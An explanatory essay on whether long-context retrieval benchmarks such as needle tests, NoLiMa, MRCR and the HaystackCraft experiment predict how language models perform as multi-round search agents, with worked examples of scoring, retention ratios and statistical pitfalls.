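# Do long-context retrieval scores predict how a model holds up in multi-round agent tasks?

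## What long-context tests and agent tasks ask of a model

A large language model takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Current models can take in a great deal of text at once, and developers often publish scores for how well a model finds a particular fact in that text. Many of the same models also work as agents, using software that lets them search, open files and take notes over many steps until a job is finished. An agent also has to find relevant facts in a large amount of text, so the fact-finding score might seem to predict how well it will do, even though an agent produces or fetches much of its own text, while the tester supplies all the text in a fact-finding test.

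### A fact in a pile of text

Models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters and 100 tokens at about 75 words, though the count varies with the model and the language. The context window is the text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text the model learned from in training, and includes in it the reply the model is writing. Several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, have windows of a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *parametric memory and context*.

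To find out whether a model can use its whole context window, testers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask a question that the sentence answers. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) includes one such sentence, which recommends sitting in Dolores Park with a sandwich when the sun is out as "the best thing to do in San Francisco". The tester then asks what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. A second version replaces San Francisco with Thornfield Hollow and Dolores Park with Harmony Glen Nature Preserve. The change matters because a model that learned about San Francisco in training might suggest a sunny park without using the hidden sentence, but it is unlikely to guess Harmony Glen.

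The planted sentence is the needle. More generally, a needle is any passage that a model must find to answer the question. A distractor is text in the input that does not help answer the question and may mislead the model. The haystack is the whole input, including needles and distractors. Distractors vary a lot in how much harm they do. If the question is about San Francisco, a guide to the best things to do in San Diego is harder to ignore than a chapter on whaling.

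Distractors like those in the San Diego example often come from a retriever, the search component that ranks documents by estimated relevance to a query. Some retrievers match words and others compare meanings, but both return near misses along with the relevant documents. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds each haystack from every document the answer requires, then adds the highest-ranked of the others until the text reaches a chosen length.

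### One question over several rounds

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what stays in the context.

Li and colleagues give the example "What continent is the country encompassing Luahoko located in?" This is a multi-hop question, meaning that a later step needs the answer to an earlier one. A model has to find the country before it can look up the continent.

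The agent starts by sending the question to the retriever unchanged. The retriever returns a batch of articles, including a short entry on Luahoko, an island in Tonga. The harness puts the articles into the model's context, and the model writes a note that Luahoko belongs to Tonga and that the continent is still unknown. It then writes its next query, "What continent is Tonga located in?" The new search returns a different batch, including an article that describes Tonga as an island country in Polynesia, which is part of Oceania. With its note and the new articles in context, the model has to decide whether it has enough information to answer. If it does, it answers "Oceania" and stops. Otherwise, it writes another note and query.

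In round *t*, the model receives the current query *q*ₜ, the list of its earlier notes *C*ₜ, and a haystack *H*(*q*ₜ) that the retriever ranks for that query. It returns a new note and a new query *q*ₜ₊₁. Both become inputs to the next round, where the note joins the list and the new query determines the haystack.

If the first note had said, loosely, that Luahoko belongs to "the Tonga", the next query might be "What continent do the Tonga live on?" Peoples in Zambia, Zimbabwe and Malawi are also called the Tonga, so the retriever could reasonably return articles about them. The model would then read accurate articles, draw the conclusion they support, and answer "Africa".

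The loose note and the articles it brought in are self-generated distractors, misleading text that the model wrote or caused the retriever to return in an earlier round. The shift from a question about a country to one about a people is an example of query drift, a gradual change in the question as the model rewrites it.

Chained questions are hard even without a bad note. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a collection of multi-hop questions, gives a simple bound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *k* steps right with probability at most *p*ᵏ. At 0.9 per step, the chance of getting four steps right is at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But the calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In the Tonga example they don't, because the bad note makes the second step much less likely to succeed.

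A model can also skip a hop. If a haystack mentions only one continent, the model can answer the Luahoko question without finding Tonga. Trivedi and colleagues tried to keep such questions out of their collection. They blanked out the earlier answer in the later question, gave the result to trained models, and dropped the pair if the models could still answer well. Without such a filter, a multi-hop test may require fewer hops than labeled.

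### Where the noise comes from

In a static test, the tester fixes the input in advance and the model answers in a single pass. The distractors may be random, or a retriever may have picked them because they resemble the needle. Either way, the tester can give every model the same articles in the same order. If one model then scores higher than another, it used the same text better, unless the difference is due to chance.

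In a multi-round test, the model's output in one round becomes part of its input in the next, so part of the noise depends on the model being tested. For example, two models can start on the Luahoko question with identical haystacks, but by the second round one model's input can include text about Polynesia while the other's includes text about Zambia.

This makes a multi-round score harder to interpret, because it mixes skill at reading with skill at producing useful notes and queries. A model that reads carefully but writes vague queries can end up with worse material to search than a mediocre reader that writes precise ones. The original question and documents do not determine what each model goes on to read, so a tester also needs to publish the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's actions, tool results and messages in one attempt.

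Working agents usually have more complicated loops than the one above. Everything in the conversation, including tool results, counts toward the context window, and a long job can fill even a million tokens. Anthropic describes several ways to handle this. The harness can have the model summarise the conversation and then start a fresh window from the summary, which is known as compaction. It can also clear old tool results, or let the model keep notes in a file and read them back later. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model continues after compaction with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. These methods save space, but they make the agent depend more on what the model wrote down. A fact left out of the summary is gone from the context unless the agent looks it up again.

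### Four measures

Testers commonly score short answers with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Precision *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer. Recall *R* is the share of words in the correct answer that the model gave. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *SQuAD* (2016), a question-answering dataset, and *BOS Summary* (2026) both use this formula. *SQuAD* ignores punctuation and articles, and takes the best match when a question has several accepted answers.

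If the correct answer is "President Barack Obama" and the model writes "Barack Obama", then *P* = 2/2, *R* = 2/3 and F1 = 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. The measure is crude enough that a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. If the correct answer is "Barack Obama", then "Barack Obama Sr.", a different man, also gets 80, while "Tonga is in Oceania" gets only 40 if the correct answer is "Oceania". In a multi-round test, a model can therefore lose points for drifting into wordier answers as well as for being wrong.

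Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If two tests rank four models the same way except for swapping the top two, the result is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. The coefficient does not reflect how far apart the models' scores are.

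The other two measures show how much of its score a model keeps when the task gets harder. Noise retention is the single-round score with distractors divided by the single-round score without them. A model that scores 75 on the needles alone and 60 with distractors has a noise retention of 60/75 = 0.80. Round retention is the score after several rounds divided by the score after one, at the same input length. If the same model falls from 60 after one round to 51 after three, its round retention is 51/60 = 0.85.

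### Predicting scores and predicting losses

People who ask whether static tests predict agent performance may want to know whether models with high static scores also tend to have high agent scores, or whether models that lose little performance to noise also lose little over repeated rounds. These two questions can have different answers, and it is easy to miss when an argument shifts from one to the other.

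The same confusion arose in research on image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) describe two hypothetical models, each tested on a standard set of images and on a set collected differently. The first model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the standard set to 0.75 on the new one, and the second's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model is still more accurate on the new images, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Which model is better depends on whether one wants the higher accuracy or the smaller drop.

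Three invented models show how far apart the two questions can get in the case of agents:

| Model | One round, no distractors | One round, with distractors | Three rounds, with distractors | Noise retention | Round retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 38 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The static scores with distractors put the models in the order A, B, C, and so do the scores after three rounds. The rank correlation is 1, and anyone who picked the best agent from the static scores would have picked correctly. But noise retention runs A, B, C while round retention runs C, B, A, a rank correlation of −1. Anyone who expected A to hold up best over several rounds because it shrugs off noise would have been wrong: A loses the largest share of its score to the extra rounds. The same guess fails for any two of the models,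 since the one that loses less to noise always loses more to repetition. (C's excellent round retention is not much of a recommendation, either. It had already lost a third of its score to the distractors.)

Taori and colleagues partly separate scores from losses. They fit a trend across ordinary models to predict accuracy on the new images from standard accuracy. They define a model's effective robustness as its actual accuracy on the new images minus the predicted accuracy. If the predicted accuracy is 0.78 and the model gets 0.76, its effective robustness is −0.02. The same approach would work for agents, given enough models to fit a trend.

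Chance errors can make the two kinds of robustness look opposed when they are not, because the single-round score with distractors can appear in both retention ratios. It is the numerator of noise retention and, when the input length is the same, the denominator of round retention. If A had scored 75 on that test by chance instead of 72, its noise retention would have risen from 0.90 to 0.94 and its round retention would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.72, with no change in the model.

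### Who needs the answer

Someone choosing a model for an agent mostly needs to predict scores. Sales material encourages buyers to assume that a model with a long context will make a good agent. For example, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* quotes a customer who raised an agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that it used fewer tokens overall. That may well be true of that agent, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models with the same window. The buyer also has to decide how many rounds to allow before the agent must answer, and score losses matter for that decision too.

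Scores from agent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) are closer to what a buyer wants to know. But Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* that many of these benchmarks may overestimate how robust an agent would be in ordinary use, because they give it only the tools for the type of task at hand.

People who judge safety claims more often need to predict what information an agent will lose as it works. A developer might argue that an agent will respect the instruction "never delete the backups" throughout a week of work because the underlying model finds nearly every needle in a million tokens. The score is good evidence that the model can find the instruction when it appears word for word in text a tester has prepared. But by the fortieth round, the agent may be working from its own summary of a summary, which has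 replaced the original instruction with "be careful with the backups".

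## How to read a score from a static retrieval test

A claim that a model finds nearly every needle in a million tokens can be based on an easy test or a very hard one. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on two static tests with inputs of about 32,000 tokens. On one test, the models score 77.0% and 75.4%, which alone would suggest that both cope with inputs of this length about equally well. On the other, they score 17.2% and 4.0%, so Qwen2.5-7B scores about four times as high as Qwen3-4B, and neither seems to cope.

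The models and the input length are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the tests. The score depends on how the testers worded the needles, what text they put around them, and what the model had to do with each needle after finding it.

### Shared words

The software developer Greg Kamradt made the needle test popular in 2023. Kamradt hid the sentence about Dolores Park in essays by the investor Paul Graham. Repeating the test with longer haystacks, and with the sentence at different depths, gives a grid that shows where a model starts to miss it. The results for the 2023 models are out of date, but later copies of the test often keep its main weakness. The needle contains nearly every word of the question, so a simple text search for "best thing to do" would find it.

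NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching"; Modarressi et al., 2025) removes that shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make the connection while reading a lot of other text. Scoring stays simple because the answer is a name.

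The two Qwen models' poor scores came from NoLiMa, and their near tie came from QA-1, a task in which one of many documents contains the answer to an ordinary factual question. The tests differ in more than wording, so the comparison isn't clean, but we can still compare how much of its own score each model kept between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Both kept almost 90% on QA-1. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B kept 47% and Qwen3-4B kept 13%.

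A low NoLiMa score can also mean that the model lacks a fact. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa questions require outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in. A model that has never heard of the Semper Opera House will fail a question about it at any length, so the score on short inputs matters. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 36.7% at 4,000 tokens, so its performance was already poor before the input became long.

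Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tried to vary by degrees how closely the needle's wording matched the question's. Its researchers wrote one question for a haystack of Graham's essays and another for a haystack of research papers. They then wrote eight needles for each question, all of which answer it. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the needle and the question. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and a similarity near 1 means that the two texts are very alike. The similarities ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions. The needle experiments and their variants took 194,480 calls to the models.

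On short inputs, the better models did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all the needles, and it fell faster for the dissimilar ones. The needle and question stayed the same while the filler grew, so the difficulty of the pair cannot explain the decline. The needle's position made no notable difference. Chroma published most of these results as charts, which show the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models need help with long inputs, though it released its code so others can repeat the work.

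Rewording the instructions can also lower a score. In *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (2024), Xu, Ye and Ren filled prompts with worked examples of many tasks, then tested models on one of them. In these results, which are now dated, GPT-4o did significantly worse in 15% of cases than it did with examples of that task alone, and the weakest open model did so in 61%. Scores dropped further when the researchers paraphrased the task's instructions.

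A model can answer correctly without using the needle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that the model must also cite the sentence that supports its answer. In some versions, a second needle contradicts common knowledge, for example by placing a famous building in the wrong city. A model that answers from memory should then get the question wrong.

### Several needles, several steps

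Kamradt's test has one needle, and the model only has to find it. RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) keeps the artificial haystack but, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) describes it, adds more types of needle and other synthetic tasks. In the variable tracking task, the tester scatters statements like "x1 = 100" and "x2 = x1" through the text and asks which variables equal 100. BABILong (Kuratov et al., 2024) does something similar with tiny stories hidden in books. In one sentence Mary takes an apple, and in another, thousands of words later, she goes to the kitchen. To say where the apple is, the model needs both sentences and has to read them in the right order.

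When a test has several needles, the scoring rule can change the result considerably. Suppose a model finds each of four needles 95% of the time, independently. If the tester gives credit for each needle, the model scores 95%. If the tester requires all four, it scores 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A reader who compares one model's "per needle" score with another's "all four" score will see a gap even if the two models retrieve equally well.

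The labs' favourite test of this kind is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). Despite its name, it is static, because the tester writes the whole conversation in advance. The conversation includes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. For example, if the user has asked for a poem about herons eight times, the model might have to reproduce the third poem.

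The common "8-needle" version has eight such requests. Only one of the eight replies is the answer. The other seven are unusually good distractors because they match the question in everything except their place in the order, and the model can't ignore them because it has to count them. OpenAI's version gives partial credit when the model's reply partly matches the original, so a score of 90% does not mean the model got 90% of the questions exactly right.

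### What fills the haystack

The needle in Kamradt's test, a sentence about eating a sandwich in the park, stands out in an essay about start-ups. *One Thousand and One Pairs* lists this among the test's limits, since a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to find. Chroma checked this by putting needles about writing and needles about research papers into both Graham's essays and a set of research papers. In Graham's essays, models found the needles about research papers more easily than the needles about writing, which blended in. In the research papers, the choice of needle hardly mattered. Chroma acknowledges that two topics are too few to settle the question.

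All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when the essays were intact. This surprised Chroma's researchers, who have no explanation for it. A stray sentence would seem easier to spot in a coherent argument. The result means that two haystacks of the same length and on the same topic can give different scores.

Distractors that resemble the needle matter more. In one of Chroma's tests, the model is asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle is to write every week. The researchers added up to four similar distractors, such as a college professor's advice to write every day and the classmate's *worst* advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. Some were much more damaging than others, so you can tell little about a test's difficulty from the number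 of distractors. *UNREAL* (2026) finds that distractors chosen by a retriever lower NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones.

When they failed with distractors present, the Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A static test normally scores both as zero, but they can have very different consequences in an agent. A model that finds no answer can search again, whereas one that gets a wrong answer may save it in its notes.

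### Finding a passage and using the whole text

In all of these tests, the answer depends on a few sentences, and the model can ignore the rest. Other tests require the model to use most of the text. Oolong (Bertsch et al., 2025) includes long lists of short items, such as messages, with questions about how many belong to a category or which category is most common. No single item contains the answer, and a model that skips a tenth of the list may get it wrong.

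In OpenAI's Graphwalks, the model gets a list of links between nodes in a network and has to trace them outward from one node, a procedure called breadth-first search. Chroma points out that a longer input also means a larger network, so a falling score could reflect either the length of the text or the amount of work. Counting tasks have the same problem, because tallying 10,000 messages would be harder than tallying 100 even for a model that read perfectly.

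LongBench v2, which Bai and colleagues released in December 2024, has 503 multiple-choice questions about real material, including long documents and code repositories. Each question has four options, which makes scoring easy but means that pure guessing would score about 25%. If a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that scores 40% may therefore be able to work out only 20% of the answers.

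*HELMET* (2024) examined whether a simple test can stand in for more realistic ones by giving the same models seven kinds of task, including synthetic retrieval, question answering over long documents, summarisation, and writing with citations. Simple needle tests did not reliably predict scores on the more realistic tasks, and scores on the different kinds of task correlated only weakly with one another. The models are old by now, so the exact correlations are out of date. All the tasks were also static, so the results don't show whether such scores predict how a model does in agent tasks.

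### Length by itself

A model may find the right passage and still fail to use it. Chroma tested models on 306 questions about past chats from LongMemEval, once with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better on the short version. Dividing the long-version score by the short-version score gives something close to noise retention, but the ratio combines several causes. The long version has more tokens, more to search, and more to confuse the model.

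Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the last of these. They took short arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice exam problems that models usually solve, and split each into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, where it is easiest to find, and the question at the end, with filler in between. In a separate run, they had the model recite the evidence and question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

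The small open model Llama-3.1-8B would have scored very well on a needle test, but its accuracy on problems fell as the input grew longer. At 30,000 tokens, it could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, as many as it could in their short versions, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. On a task that only required adding up three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while recitation dropped by only 8%.

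The researchers' other experiments partly answer the objection that reciting a fact on request is different from finding it unprompted while solving a problem. They first replaced the filler with blank spaces, which left almost nothing to confuse the model. Then they masked the filler, so that the model could draw only on the evidence and the question, and only the distance between them increased. Performance still fell in both cases, and it also fell when they moved the evidence to just before the question. Across five models, the drops ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

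The effect is much less regular than that range suggests. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic word problems and nothing on the sums, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on the word problems. The figures for Claude 3.5 are identical on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error. The results show that a model can retrieve well and still reason poorly, but these models are now well behind the best, so the results don't show how large the gap is in a current model.

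As a remedy, Du and colleagues also suggest having the model recite the evidence first, then answer from a new, short prompt that contains the recitation. This raised GPT-4o's score on RULER by up to 4%. An agent does something similar when it writes a note and works from that instead of the source. But nobody checks most of an agent's notes, whereas Du and colleagues had checked how faithfully their models could recite.

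In one of Chroma's static tests, the model's own output fills much of the context. The model has to copy a run of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word, such as "apple", repeats throughout except for a single variant, such as "apples". Each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, and all the models got worse as the runs grew. On a run of 2,500 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro at one point stopped repeating "golden" and produced a string of nonsense syllables. The task involves no searching and hardly any reasoning, so it is very different from an agent's work, but it does show errors appearing when a model works from text it has partly written itself.

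### When every model scores 99

A test that nearly every model passes cannot reliably rank them, a problem called the ceiling effect. Suppose two models would get 99% and 98% right with unlimited questions, but each answers only 100. If their errors are independent, the weaker model will come out ahead about 18% of the time and the two will tie about 21% of the time, so the better model will come out ahead only about 60% of the time. On a harder test of the same length, where the same models would get 75% and 60% right with unlimited questions, the weaker one would come out ahead only about 1% of the time.

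The standard error of the difference between two scores is √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*], where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true success rates and *n* is the number of questions. For rates of 99% and 98% on 100 questions, the standard error is 1.7 points, larger than the one-point gap between the models. The tester would need about 1,200 questions for the gap to be twice the standard error.

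A ceiling also makes it harder to compare a retrieval test with other tests. If four models score 100, 99, 99 and 98, their rank correlation with an agent test will depend largely on chance differences of a question or two, so a low correlation won't show that retrieval is irrelevant to agents. The ratios also become less informative, because every model appears to have a noise retention of nearly 1. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, as on NoLiMa, where Qwen3-4B's 4.0% leaves little room for a worse model to score lower.

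When models score near the maximum on a retrieval test, the usual fix is a longer input or a harder question, but scores then rise on the new test too. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog post from March 2026, calls the 8-needle version of MRCR the most stringent retrieval test of its kind and reports a score of 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published later that year, reports 96.3% for the same range.

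### Scores for recent models

The table gives long-context scores for several models of 2026, all in per cent except for Graphwalks, which uses F1.

| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.8 (128K, average) | 54.0 (1M) |
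| Claude Mythos 5 | Graphwalks, breadth-first search | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Graphwalks, breadth-first search | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI and the Gemini figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The Claude figures come from Agentpedia, a site about AI tools, which took them from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. All three companies have since released newer models: GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

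Readers can safely compare scores from the same company, such as GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, but comparing across companies is much riskier. OpenAI's 96.3% covers every length from 512,000 to a million tokens, while Google's 54.0% is for exactly a million, the hardest point in that range. The two companies also use different versions of MRCR. OpenAI's comparison table gives no long-context scores for Claude or Gemini, and its scores for OpenAI models are the best each model reached at any reasoning setting. A buyer may not want to pay for that much reasoning.

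A score can depend as much on the task as on the company. On Graphwalks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scores 79.4 when it has to search outward through the network and 97.5 on the easier task of finding the nodes that link directly to a given one. Opus 4.8 scores 68.1 and 83.3 on the same two tasks. Either task's score could appear under the headline "Graphwalks, 1M".

It also helps to check where a curve stops. *Long Context Benchmarks* notes that GPT-5.2's nearly perfect results made it look unbeatable, but its curve ended at 256,000 tokens, the limit of the model's context window. GPT-5.4, which has a larger window, then showed a decline beyond that point.

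An MRCR score measures retrieval from a fixed text, not whether a model loses details when its earlier work is repeatedly summarized. The programmer Simon Willison took GPT-6 Astra's results as a sign that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's long-running problems, which is a fair reading of the scores for that kind of retrieval. But even this model does not keep everything in its context window during long jobs. OpenAI released it with an experimental feature in Codex, its coding agent, that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows. OpenAI says it added the feature because repeated summaries can lose details, such as why a fix failed.

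Shortening the text can lower a model's score. The Qwen experiments also included LLMLingua-2, a tool that compresses a prompt by deleting words it rates as unimportant. At 32,000 tokens, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on QA-1 from 77.0% to 49.4%. An agent's summary should do better than a word-deleting tool, but you can't tell by how much from a score on the full text.

### What a static test is good for

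Static tests take little work to run, because a tester can write one needle, hide it in thousands of haystacks and mark the answers automatically. They also allow much more control than an agent task does. Chroma could change the wording of a needle and leave everything else alone, and Du and colleagues could replace an essay with blank spaces. Nobody can do that with text that the model produces during a task. Xu and colleagues similarly say that their own test lets developers see which part of a long prompt causes trouble.

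*VTCBench* (2025) describes the plain needle test as a useful check of whether a context window works at a basic level, and an easy test is right for that purpose. If a model cannot find "never delete the backups" when a tester has put those exact words in the input, no one should trust it to find them in a week's worth of its own tool results. A model that passes can find the words in the simple case, but it may still fail in other ways.

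Failure on a retrieval test is informative only at the context lengths the agent will use. A model that starts to miss needles at 500,000 tokens may do well in a harness that caps the context at 50,000.

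## Repeating the test over several rounds: the HaystackCraft experiment

Needle scores and agent scores usually come from tests with different questions, documents and software, so it is hard to say why a model does well on one and poorly on the other. Li and colleagues built a test called HaystackCraft that keeps most of these things the same. A model first answers questions about Wikipedia in a single pass, then answers questions from the same set over two or three rounds, writing its own notes and search queries.

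The researchers tested 15 models. They ran twelve on the static half of the experiment and eight on the multi-round half, with five in both. They ran the three strongest of the eight (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) only on the multi-round half, so the static scores for these three come from the one-round runs in that half.

### Wikipedia as a haystack

HaystackCraft uses the 6.95 million articles of English Wikipedia and the links between them. For almost any question, a collection this large has articles that look relevant but are wrong, such as ones about a different person with the same name or a town in the wrong country.

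Of the 500 questions, 100 need one hop, 290 need two, 78 need three and 32 need four. The one-hop questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and the others come from MuSiQue. Both collections are older than the copy of Wikipedia in the test, so the researchers checked the questions by hand and removed those that were ambiguous or had outdated answers.

All the models have almost certainly seen Wikipedia in training, and some of the questions too. When the researchers asked the questions without any articles, every model scored above zero. Scores rose substantially when they supplied the articles needed to answer each question, so memory cannot explain most of the performance.

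Once all the needles are in, the retriever's top-ranked distractors fill the rest of the haystack. Suppose a question needs two articles of 1,500 tokens each. An 8,000-token haystack then has room for 5,000 tokens of distractors, perhaps a few articles, while a 128,000-token haystack has room for 125,000. The researchers also ran each question with the needles alone. They counted tokens the same way for every model, so all the models got the same amount of text.

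The needles have to be added by hand because a search would often miss them. Even the best search method's top 160 results included only 38% of the articles needed for four-hop questions, compared with 93% for one-hop questions. Because the needles are always present, a wrong answer in the static test cannot be due to a missing article.

### Three ways to search, and the links

The first retriever, BM25, is a "sparse" method that ranks an article highly if it contains the query's words, with rare words counting for more than common ones. The second is a "dense" method that uses a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to rank articles by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The third is a hybrid of the two.

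Each method also has a version that uses Personalized PageRank to rerank the results based on links between Wikipedia articles. The procedure models a reader who starts at one of the top search results. At each step, the reader either follows a random link or jumps back to one of the starting articles. The more often the reader visits an article, the higher it ranks. For BM25, the researchers used ten starting articles and an even chance of continuing, so the reader follows one link on average before jumping back. An article that shares the query's words but has few links to the other results tends to drop.

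The table shows static F1 scores for six of the 12 models, first with the needles alone and then with 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Needles alone | BM25 | Dense | BM25 with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 37.1 |
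| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | 37.2 | 31.5 | 42.8 |

All 12 models scored lower at 128,000 tokens than with the needles alone, whichever search method filled the haystack, but the size of the drop varied widely. With BM25, o4-mini had a noise retention of 0.89 and Llama-3.1-70B had one of 0.45. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the same score on the needles alone but differed by 21 points in the long haystack. The larger Llama model also fell behind the smaller one there.

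For 11 of the 12 models, dense search produced more harmful distractors than BM25 at the longer lengths. This makes sense because an article close to the question in meaning is easier to mistake for the answer than one that only shares some words with it. Li and colleagues make the same point in a shorter version of the study, which covers ten models and only the static test. The hybrid method was the best of the three at finding the right articles before reranking, but its distractors were not consistently harder than the others'.

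At 128,000 tokens, using the links raised 11 of the 12 BM25 scores by 0.8 to 6.5 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by 1.3. The headline figure, an improvement of up to 44%, is for Llama-3.1-70B with hybrid search, which went from 25.1 to 36.2. That is a large gain, but the model was doing very badly without the links. The same change raised o4-mini's score by about two points.

The links improved the search and made the distractors less harmful. Better search therefore doesn't always make a haystack harder, even though a good retriever finds more convincing near misses.

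### How much of the harm comes from length

A haystack of 128,000 tokens contains more distractors than one of 8,000, so HaystackCraft's static scores don't separate the harm from length from the harm from content. Liu (2026) tried to separate them in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using five small open models. In Liu's task, the model has to produce a secret code that one sentence in the text provides, such as 4821 for the river. The rest of the text is either neutral, such as random words, or many similar sentences about secret codes.

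With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B got at least 96% of the answers right at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With the similar sentences, it got between 11% and 21% right at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu explains the difference by how a model divides its attention, the weight it gives each earlier token when it writes the next one. The share that goes to the needle is

*a*\* = e^(*s*\*) / (e^(*s*\*) + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)),

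where *s*\* is the needle's relevance score inside the model and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the needle scores 10 and a thousand neutral tokens each score 0. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the needle still gets 96% of the attention. Add one rival that also scores 10, and the needle's share falls to 49%. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/*a*\* explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of the length explained at most 8%.

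The result is less dramatic than the title suggests. Most of the harm came from sentences that gave a different code for the *same* river. Nothing in the text marks one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Sentences about the codes of other things did little damage in short texts. Every long text included at least one contradiction, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those sentences there. The distractors in HaystackCraft are mostly accurate articles about something else, so they are closer to the sentences that did little damage. Liu does show that a small model can ignore a lot of neutral text when the task is simple retrieval.

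Liu's experiments also weaken Du and colleagues' earlier finding that masked filler hurts performance. Liu found a similar drop on exam questions, but in the retrieval task, masking the filler at 32,000 tokens lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Masking itself seems to hurt performance, perhaps because it leaves long gaps between positions, which don't occur in training. Blank spaces still hurt in Liu's tests, where 4,096 tokens of them cut one model's exam score from 59.1% to 36.0%. Length may therefore matter more for reasoning than for retrieval.

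### The order of the articles

HaystackCraft normally puts the articles in the retriever's order, with the highest-ranked first. It also compares scores in this order with the average score over three random orders. With BM25 at 128,000 tokens, Gemma-3-27B scored 51.7 in the ranked order and 38.9 in random order. For o4-mini, the difference was only 0.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse in the ranked order when dense search chose the articles.

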